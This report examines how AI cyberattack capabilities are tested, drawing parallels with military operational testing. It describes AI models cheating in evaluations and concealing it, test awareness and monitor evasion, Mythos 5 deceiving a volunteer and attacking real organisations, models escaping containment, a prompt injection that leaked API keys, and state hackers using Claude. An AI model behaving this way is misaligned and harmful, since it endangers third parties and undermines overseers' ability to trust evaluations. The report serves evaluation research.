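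OpenAI's threshold for a Critical rating depends on hardened targets, so its own tests provided stronger evidence for that rating than Irregular's did. Irregular's result was also more reassuring than OpenAI's, although people often expect an independent tester to be stricter, as Gilmore was with the Manpack. OpenAI had designed its test to see how far the model could get alone over many hours, and the different choice of targets may also explain some of the gap. If the public had seen only Irregular's report, it would have had a less alarming picture of Astra than OpenAI had.

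### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on July 23, after the first release but before the planned publication of the weights. Testing before the weights are published matters more than testing before the first release, because nobody can recall published weights.

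CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones" and finished one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, averaged 11. The institutes also used ExploitBench, where a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes. The leading American models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

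Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the leading models, but its one complete attack shows that an open-weight model can carry one out. In a separate analysis earlier that month, AISI had estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to prepare for attackers using open-weight models, who have no account that a company could close.

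The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the closed models tested are therefore not the ones the public can use. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks in any of these tests. Testing without working safeguards is much less of a problem for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals. Such a test fairly represents what a determined attacker will have.

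The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and the model's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

### What the results change

The results give developers a chance to improve safeguards before release, as OpenAI did after AISI's jailbreak. Governments can warn defenders about what is coming. It is harder to find a case where a published outside test decided whether a company released a model.

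The US government has nevertheless intervened in releases. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain export licences before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order came after researchers found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign and American users apart, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed but told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

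Officials still describe the system as voluntary. In July, a White House official said the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", while The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that companies would need explicit approval for their lists of early users. Even if companies need no formal approval, one that has seen a competitor lose its customers overnight has a strong reason to cooperate.

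This is almost the reverse of the military arrangement, in which the operational test is compulsory but officials can still buy equipment that did badly. AI developers have no equivalent federal duty to complete a test, but the government can still put heavy pressure on them, and outsiders can't see which results would prompt it. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part know the details.

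Testers vary a lot in how much they publish. AISI regularly publishes its methods and results. CAISI's freedom to publish was in doubt in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI did publish the Kimi K3 results a month later, but they showed a Chinese model behind American ones, which is easier for an American agency to release than a finding that an American model is dangerous.

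AISI has a different problem, getting access to the models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people in July during one of AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests afterwards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

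Later in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 with AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this to Politico's unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it. A senior American official told Politico that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI's independence from developers therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have models to test.

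### Independence and realism are separate

An operational test needs both an independent evaluator and realistic conditions. Outside tests of AI always have some independence, but they can be as artificial as a developer's in-house tests. A developer can test its own model under realistic conditions.

| | Simplified targets | Real software or real work |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer runs the test** | In-house capture-the-flag tasks | OpenAI's attacks on a current browser; use by its own staff |
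| **An outsider runs the test** | AISI's ranges | Irregular's FrontierCyber |

AISI's range tests resemble the Army's developmental tests of the Manpack on the quiet proving ground at Fort Huachuca. A model's attack on an undefended practice network is also a developmental test, even when a government institute runs it.

FrontierCyber has more realistic targets, but it tests a model against pieces of software and hardware, not against an organisation whose staff might notice the attack. It also doesn't involve the people who would misuse the model. In a fully operational test, an independent group would give the release version to people who resemble likely attackers and have them attack a defended network. None of the outside tests described here does all of that.

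The distinction matters because readers can mistake "independently tested" for a claim about real-world performance. AISI's independence is a good reason to believe that Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts, but not that it would do equally well against a bank. The second claim requires evidence about the bank's defences, whoever collects it.

A tester can also be independent in some ways and not in others. AISI doesn't sell AI models, but it relies on developers for access to theirs. Irregular works with the companies whose models it tests, so it may want to be invited back, although its report on Astra didn't play down the danger. The NSA has less need of a developer's goodwill, but part of its job is breaking into foreign networks, and it may want a model that is good at that.

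In the American system, the NSA's director both helps write the test and decides which models meet the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process would have the expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, including one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and AI developers don't fund them. But government agencies do, including some whose work the centres would be checking, so the centres would be more independent of developers than of those agencies.

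### Independence without enough staff

An evaluator can remain legally independent but lose much of its usefulness, as the Pentagon's operational test office did. On May 27, 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to stop any work the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had simplified some procedures but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list.

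The people responsible for individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that soldiers would receive weapons with undocumented operational faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure offices made classified work harder.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews with employees who had reasons to dislike the cuts, and GAO doesn't identify a weapon that failed because of them. But it's easy to see how the cuts could weaken oversight without making the final report look much different. An evaluator with too many programs reads fewer test plans closely, and one who has spent a career on ships may not notice what is missing from a plan to test a satellite.

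Some of the employees also worried that the military services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests. GAO asks Congress to consider whether explicit rules are needed for overseeing programs that use this route, and whether the office's director has enough authority over staffing. GAO also raises the possibility of the Pentagon having its own data repository, since the office now relies on one run by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

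For AI, staff shortages could be even more damaging because there is less time and the systems change faster. A testing team without a browser security expert might give Astra a poor scaffold, see it fail and report that its ability is low. The report would be wrong even though nobody had interfered with it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would help with expertise, but the contract stoppage shows that outside help can also disappear quickly.

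### Proposals for mandatory testing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks and accept outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

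Some of this would fix problems with the voluntary system. Evaluators inside a company could test several checkpoints during training and then the final version, instead of relying on a single copy handed over shortly before release. A legal duty would stop a developer from leaving out a tester whose findings it disliked. It could also make the government more predictable, if the law specified which results justify blocking a model.

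Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had been President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. A large developer can pay for secure offices for evaluators and wait out a three-month delay, but a small competitor with one product might not survive it. Anthropic also has a direct interest in clearer rules after losing access to its own market in June.

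Sacks had made a related objection that month, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the United States would depart from its "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril". Kimi K3 lends this objection some support, because an American law could delay American models while Moonshot went on publishing weights that anyone can download. But Kimi K3 also shows why governments want their own testers. AISI and CAISI could assess the model within a week only because they had already built the range and tested other models on it.

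The capture objection is a good reason to limit the duty to developers of the most capable models and to keep those developers from choosing or paying their evaluators. It is a weaker argument against outside testing itself, because without outside testing, developers would continue to evaluate their own models.

Requiring outside testing by law would not alone make the tests realistic. A developer could comply by sending each model to an institute with an undefended range and too few staff to build a better one. A useful law would also have to name who runs the test, give them access to the release version, and fund people who can attack defended networks.

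## How realistic the tests are

In the military's operational tests, the users, equipment, defences and threats must all be representative of real operations. In the Manpack's tests, the threat was a mock enemy. An AI model in a cyber test is on the attacking side, so testers have to recreate the target network and defenders that an attacker would face, along with the person directing the model and the resources an attacker would have, such as time and computing power.

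### The target network

AISI started with public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University published in June, shows how much harder realistic targets are for models. The researchers tested six models on two kinds of target. The first is a set of 15 real web applications, including WordPress, with 110 flaws. Of these, 56 were public, 18 were undisclosed, and the researchers planted the other 36. The second is a set of eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 are on a useful attack route, and the other 113 are decoys.

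In the basic version of the test, the model gets only a web address or an entry point to the network. It may take up to 150 steps against a web application or 500 against a network, and has at most two hours for either. A web attack counts only if it goes through the right page and has a real effect, such as reading a random string from the database.

| Model | Web flaws exploited, average of three attempts | Network tasks completed, average of three attempts | Network tasks completed at least once in three | Average minutes per network (limit 120) |
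|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 92 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 81 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% | 111 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% | 104 |

Most failures happened because the model didn't find the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six away. On the networks, models spent many steps on machines with no weakness. One task required breaking into a company wiki, finding a password there, using it to read the source code of another program and then attacking that program. The models broke into the wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never found the password. A capture-the-flag task, where the player knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, would not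 have revealed this problem.

All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers a harder range that AISI built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). This range has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier 32-step range and no planted route for the attacker to find. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the older range, never did. As with Irregular's FrontierCyber, the lack of a planted route makes the test more realistic, because an attacker can keep trying and still find no way in.

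Testers can also attack a live network, with its owner's permission. Stanford researchers did this in December 2025 to compare AI agents with professional penetration testers. A live network contains forgotten machines and odd settings that a range's designer might not think of, but the test is hard to repeat because the owner will want to fix whatever the testers find. The British government has tried frontier models in its own cyber defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the science and technology ministry (DSIT) and NCSC, cites the limits of synthetic environments as a reason to look beyond them. Those trials concern defence, so they don't show how well a model attacks.

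Some of the best evidence about live targets comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environments, had left it on. The models got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. When one model couldn't reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and found one that it could break into.

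A range with a single target represents an attacker who wants a particular victim. A criminal who will rob anyone can do what that model did and look for the weakest of thousands of targets. A model that fails on a well-built range may still be very useful to such a criminal.

### The defenders

In July 2026, AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. This doesn't quite match Ghanem's account from 17 months earlier, which described an approach that included defensive tools. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newest range had stronger controls but still no security team watching. Without a team, controls could still block an attack, but nobody would become suspicious and disconnect a machine.

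The Fudan benchmark partly fills this gap. Four of its eight networks require the model to evade defences. Some have antivirus software, and some have honeypots, which are fake services set up only to attract intruders. Some machines restart from time to time, so the model needs a way to get back in. On some networks, an AI agent acts as the defender and reacts to signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins.

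Liu and colleagues found that the models dealt with antivirus software better than with monitoring. When the software deleted a malicious file, a model could alter the file and quickly regain access. But the models kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs.

An AI defender is a reasonable start but not a substitute for a trained team. It monitors the network all night without fatigue, but it may not phone the employee whose password has just been used from two places.

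Real defenders also vary widely. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. But when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed and run it. Testing on a range with no defenders probably greatly overestimates a model's chances against a large bank, but it may be roughly accurate for a small company with nobody monitoring its systems. Testers should therefore say which kind of organisation their range is meant to represent.

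### The person directing the model

Military operational tests use trained operators. Most tests of AI cyberattack capability have no operator, whereas a real attacker would choose the target, notice when the model was stuck and decide which risks to take.

The Fudan researchers' hints suggest roughly how much a well-informed person could add. When they told GPT-5.5 which web pages had flaws and what type of flaw to look for, its success rate rose from 16.1 to 33.0 percent. On the networks, details of specific weaknesses raised its success rate from 31.7 to 46.3 percent. However, these hints were always correct, and a human partner's wouldn't be. Someone who already knows where all the flaws are also may not need much help from a model.

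Even a person without inside knowledge could help the model by changing its plan. GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt to attack a vulnerable messaging service with a standard hacking toolkit, but succeeded in another when it wrote its own attack program. A competent operator watching the first attempt might have suggested writing a program instead.

A beginner could make things worse by choosing a bad target or misreading the results. Testers have to recruit beginners to measure how much a model helps them.

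The person using a model also has to deal with its refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of the Fudan network trials, and the researchers excluded those trials from its success rate. DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals were easy to get past. AISI repeated the request a few times, which a beginner would probably try too.

### Time, money and tokens

The token budget can affect a test result as much as the choice of model. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested the same models with budgets from small to very large. About 8 percent of AISI's short cyber tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. No model finished AISI's older cyber range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

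Longer tasks need larger token budgets. An agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A small budget therefore cuts off the hardest attacks first. In the results, a model that ran out of tokens looks the same as one that didn't know what to do next.

AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models it had tested could complete tasks that take a person roughly two hours with 80 percent reliability. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that task length to 14 hours.

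Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI earlier estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months, based on tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million. If growth is exponential, that shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models can be too small to show much of what this year's can do. AISI now tries to find a "minimum informative budget" by raising the limit until the model stops solving harder tasks.

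Time limits cause the same problem. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes on the Fudan networks, where the limit was 120, so many of its attempts probably ran out of time. Part of its low score may be due to a slow connection to the model rather than a lack of skill.

For an attacker, the cost of success matters more than the success rate. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and failures have no other consequences, the average cost of a success is

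$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a task that a model solves 1 percent of the time at a dollar per attempt. Even at that low success rate, a success costs only 100 dollars on average. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its older range cost 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on the newest range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about 50 dollars of computing. At these prices, many criminals could afford to fail often. Against an active defender, though, failures have other consequences, so dividing the price of an attempt by the success rate makes the attack look cheaper than it is.

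Better tools and prompts can also raise a score, but they don't always. The Fudan researchers tried PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for penetration testing, on tasks that all six models had failed. It failed for much the same reason as the models had. After its first success, it did not search for passwords and internal information.

### Errors in both directions

| Feature of the test | Usual effect on how dangerous the model looks |
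|---|---|
| No active defender | Too dangerous, because noisy attacks succeed |
| A planted route | Too dangerous, because persistence always has a chance of paying off |
| Safeguards switched off | Too dangerous for ordinary customers, about right for someone who steals the model |
| One fixed target | Not dangerous enough for criminals who will attack anyone |
| No phishing or other deception of people | Not dangerous enough, because attackers often start there |
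| No skilled operator | Not dangerous enough for experts |
| A small budget, poor tools or a weak prompt | Not dangerous enough |

Nobody has measured most of these errors, and they affect different attacks, so they may not cancel out, even roughly. If the target is a small company that nobody is watching, leaving defenders out of the test hardly matters, but a small test budget may matter a lot. If the target is a bank, the lack of defenders could easily be the larger error.

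A test is more useful when its unrealistic conditions all make the attack easier or all make it harder. If a model fails with a large budget, a planted route and no defender, it would probably do worse against a guarded network, so the failure is reassuring. If a model succeeds on a small budget against a live team of defenders, a real attacker with more money could probably do at least as well. But if a model with a small budget fails on an undefended range, testers learn very little about how a better-funded attacker would do against a guarded network.

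Nobody was watching for intruders on the newest AISI range, so the Astra models' success there does not prove that they could beat an alert security team. GPT-6.2 Astra also had a head start because of a setup error, as Thesis9 points out. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are easier to interpret, because it couldn't get in even with nobody watching. This interpretation assumes that Sol's budget was large enough.

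### Breaking the rules of a test

A cyber test has rules about which systems the model may attack and how it may get the answer. Real attackers don't follow such rules, and models often don't either.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, used an AI monitor to read the full record of each attempt and flag any action that was out of scope or forbidden. All five models tested tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which led AISI to think that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's ability.

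The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. One task was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. A model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

A model that cheats without being caught gets credit for an attack it didn't carry out. AISI's staff read the records behind its published results and believe no successful cheating has inflated those results. The same kind of cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

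Asking a model about cheating is not a reliable way to detect it. The models' answers did not consistently disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in question in 87 percent of its cheating cases.

Testers should keep some of the attempts that broke the rules. Breaking into the machine running the test shows quite a lot about a model's hacking skill, even though the model attacked the wrong thing, whereas looking up a published solution shows little. The best record of a break-in would mark the intended task as failed and describe the break-in separately.

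### Models that suspect a test

Soldiers in a field test know they are being tested, and a model may also detect that it is. If it behaves better as a result, the test won't show how it behaves in real use. It could also do badly on purpose to seem less dangerous.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later Astra models to always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course, and worries that the tests will become more misleading.

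Test awareness is a more serious problem for tests of what a model chooses to do than for tests of what it can do. A model that knows it is on a cyber range still has to find a way in. Awareness would make an ability test misleading mainly if the model held back, and a model that broke into AISI's hardest range in all 12 attempts was evidently not holding back much there. A low score from a model with strong test awareness would deserve more suspicion, because the model might have held back.

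In the accidents with live systems, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test. In July, Anthropic accepted that its models had believed their instructions, which said they were in a simulation. By September, after a closer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real but kept finding reasons to dismiss it.

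The investigators reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited its input. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

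Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of the runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would behave on a real network. It also doesn't show that they would be safe whenever they thought a network was real, because Mythos 5's mistake was in judging what was real.

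### What realism costs

Making a test more like a real attack also makes it easier for the test to become one. Internet access is the clearest example. Real attackers use it to download tools and read about newly discovered flaws, so a model without it is at an artificial disadvantage. But internet access could also let the model attack systems outside the test.

AISI used to leave internet access on for this reason. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 test in which seven models made 122 attempts at two ranges. In ten attempts, the models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

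AISI hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, and some had received faulty instructions that made the intended route seem impossible. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some attempts where the instructions were correct. One agent damaged the measurement too, by leaving messages and accounts on a public website. Later agents found and used them, so the attempts were no longer independent.

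The incident also showed abilities that many tests leave out. The Fudan benchmark, for example, doesn't cover deceiving people or attacking an organisation through the software it depends on. Mythos 5 tried both without anyone suggesting them. Testers can't safely let a model deceive strangers, so they would have to recruit consenting participants, who would be on their guard.

Problems of this kind weren't limited to cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact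 to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

AISI chose a narrower remedy. Its testers must now justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default. It is adding controls over which addresses a model can reach and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also checks that the intended solution works, since an impossible task seems to encourage a model to look for unintended ones.

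Anthropic's approach is safer while the monitoring is still unproven, and it has little downside for tests that don't need the internet. For attack tests, AISI's approach should eventually give better measurements, because a model that can download a public tool but can't post anything is closer to a real attacker than one that is completely cut off from the internet. But the controls have to keep the model contained, and OpenAI's models got out in July through an internal service meant to supply software packages.

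Testers could instead copy parts of the internet onto the range, including software registries and technical documentation. A model could then fetch what it needs without touching anything real, but this might also make models more likely to confuse real and simulated systems. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, the research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and at first concluded that it was on a full replica. If replicas become common, a model that reaches the real internet by accident will have more reason to believe that it is on a replica and may attack what it finds there.

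## Monitoring after release as continued testing

Once a model is on sale, people can use it to attack real organisations, and the developer can observe part of what they do. This gives the developer evidence about real attackers, victims and defenders, who are mostly absent from tests before release. The military also collects evidence on equipment in service, but it continues to run planned tests.

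### What the military does after fielding

Follow-on operational testing repeats the user trials after something important has changed. It can confirm that an earlier fix worked and also reveal a new problem, as the Manpack's 2014 test did.

Developmental testing also continues after a system enters service. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103 lists eleven kinds of change whose risks testers should assess during this period, from routine software releases to new methods of attack. The program has to maintain a realistic test environment, such as a laboratory copy of the system, for as long as the system is in use. After a repair, testers check that it works and hasn't created another weakness.

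Instruction 3600.03, which covers the military's own attack tools, also requires developers and testers to report changes to the tool and to its target. If the enemy port replaced its servers, for example, they would review what had changed since the last test, estimate the risk to the mission and recommend whether to test again. The official responsible for such tools in that military service then decides whether to retest.

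The Department of War also requires evaluators to keep evaluating attack tools after they enter use, with data from real operations. The instruction lists battle damage as observable only on an adversary's network, so a commander would have to use the port tool to learn whether it stopped the cargo.

The first two columns below paraphrase the two documents, and the others suggest how the same triggers could apply to AI.

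| Change | Document | AI counterpart | What testers could rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new software release | Manual | A new checkpoint | Tests of ability and safeguards |
| A new component | Manual | A new tool, such as web access | Tasks the model failed without it |
| A new method of attack | Manual | A newly discovered jailbreak | Attacks on the safeguards |
| A change in suppliers or connected systems | Manual | An outside service that passes requests to the model | Account checks and monitoring |
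| A change in how units use the system | Manual | Cheaper tokens, so attackers can afford longer attempts | Range tests with larger budgets |
| A modification to the attack tool | Instruction | A loosened or repaired safeguard | Tests of what the safeguards block |
| Conversion of an ordinary product into an attack tool | Instruction | A new scaffold around a public model | Range tests with that scaffold |
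| Use beyond what earlier tests covered | Instruction | Public release of a model that only security teams had used | Tests with beginners and criminals in mind |
| A change in the target | Instruction | New patches or detection software | Range tests with current defences |

The rules for attack tools work because people who change a tool must report the change, but an outsider who writes a new scaffold has no such duty to the AI developer. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) advised defenders on intruders using ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks to break into networks at machine speed. A developer may first learn of such a scaffold from an attack.

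Forecasts of the threat can also become outdated quickly. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months replaced an estimate of eight months made three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A retest schedule based on the older figure would soon have been too slow.

### How developers look for misuse

Detection begins with classifiers and probes, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. A single exchange is seldom strong evidence of misuse, because a network administrator and an attacker might both want a script that finds open connections. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore emphasises patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges.

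Human investigators are necessary because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and the software flags 90 percent of these and 1 percent of the honest accounts. It would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest customers. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker, so banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards or investigators had identified as breaking its cyber rules. It found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones more in how they organise AI agents than in their technical skill. Anthropic then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to detect the riskiest behaviour.

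Developers also publish some of their cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders can search for in their own records. Anthropic also shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this was appropriate.

Account bans work poorly against stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model, because a thief can find another key after one is cancelled. In one case, attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a lone political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners.

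### A Russian espionage group that used Claude

The most detailed case in Anthropic's September report concerns a group it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

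The group used AI throughout its operations:

1. It gathered public information and examined email and remote access systems to build lists of targets.
2. Automated workflows registered web domains, set up servers and sent phishing emails. The main technique abused a genuine sign-in process for cloud email.
3. In some intrusions, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks under the group's direction.
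4. Claude extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.
5. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, they altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer noticed it, and then prepared the new version for use.

People stepped in mainly to improve the instructions behind these workflows.

The fifth step, rebuilding malware after it is detected, is the most important for testers. AISI's ranges couldn't have shown this because they had no defensive tools. The Fudan benchmark, which included antivirus software, came closer, but GTG-20006 routinely rebuilt malware throughout an espionage operation. The earlier formula for repeated attacks assumed a fixed chance $d$ that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out. An attacker who rebuilds the malware after each detection can lower $d$ over time, so a test with a single detection and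 no chance to adapt would underestimate the threat.

The case also involved deceiving people, which most ranges leave out. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it had prepared fake prompts to get the guests to install malware. A model that scored badly at breaking into servers could still have helped with much of this.

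The group did not need Anthropic's most capable models either. All the cyber cases in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. A different group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, used these less powerful models to find more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic thinks AI's help across the whole kill chain is a greater danger than the mass production of exploits that many commentators worry about.

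It is harder to say how much Claude added. Midnight Blizzard was skilled before it used AI, and nobody can compare this campaign with an identical one run without Claude. Anthropic's account also doesn't include a count of failed attempts. The company says that, "at least in theory", attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

### Mythos and Fable as limited fielding

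A developer can limit the damage from a bad surprise by giving a new model to a few users first. The military's limit on early production serves a similar purpose.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards.

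Glasswing had several features of an operational test. Professionals used Mythos, in the version Anthropic had released to them, on real software they needed to protect. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 still had to direct the models and check their findings. But Glasswing's users were defenders, so it couldn't show what criminals would do with Mythos or whether safeguards would stop them.

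Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported on May 20 that early fears about the model looked exaggerated. Most attackers couldn't use the model during those six weeks, so the lack of a disaster is weak evidence that it was harmless and better evidence that restricting access worked.

Limited access also makes the people who have it targets. One Russian-speaking criminal group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated evaluation system processed, which caused the system to reveal its API keys. The group then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. It never got access to the unreleased model, but developers have to consider the security of every outside tester and early customer.

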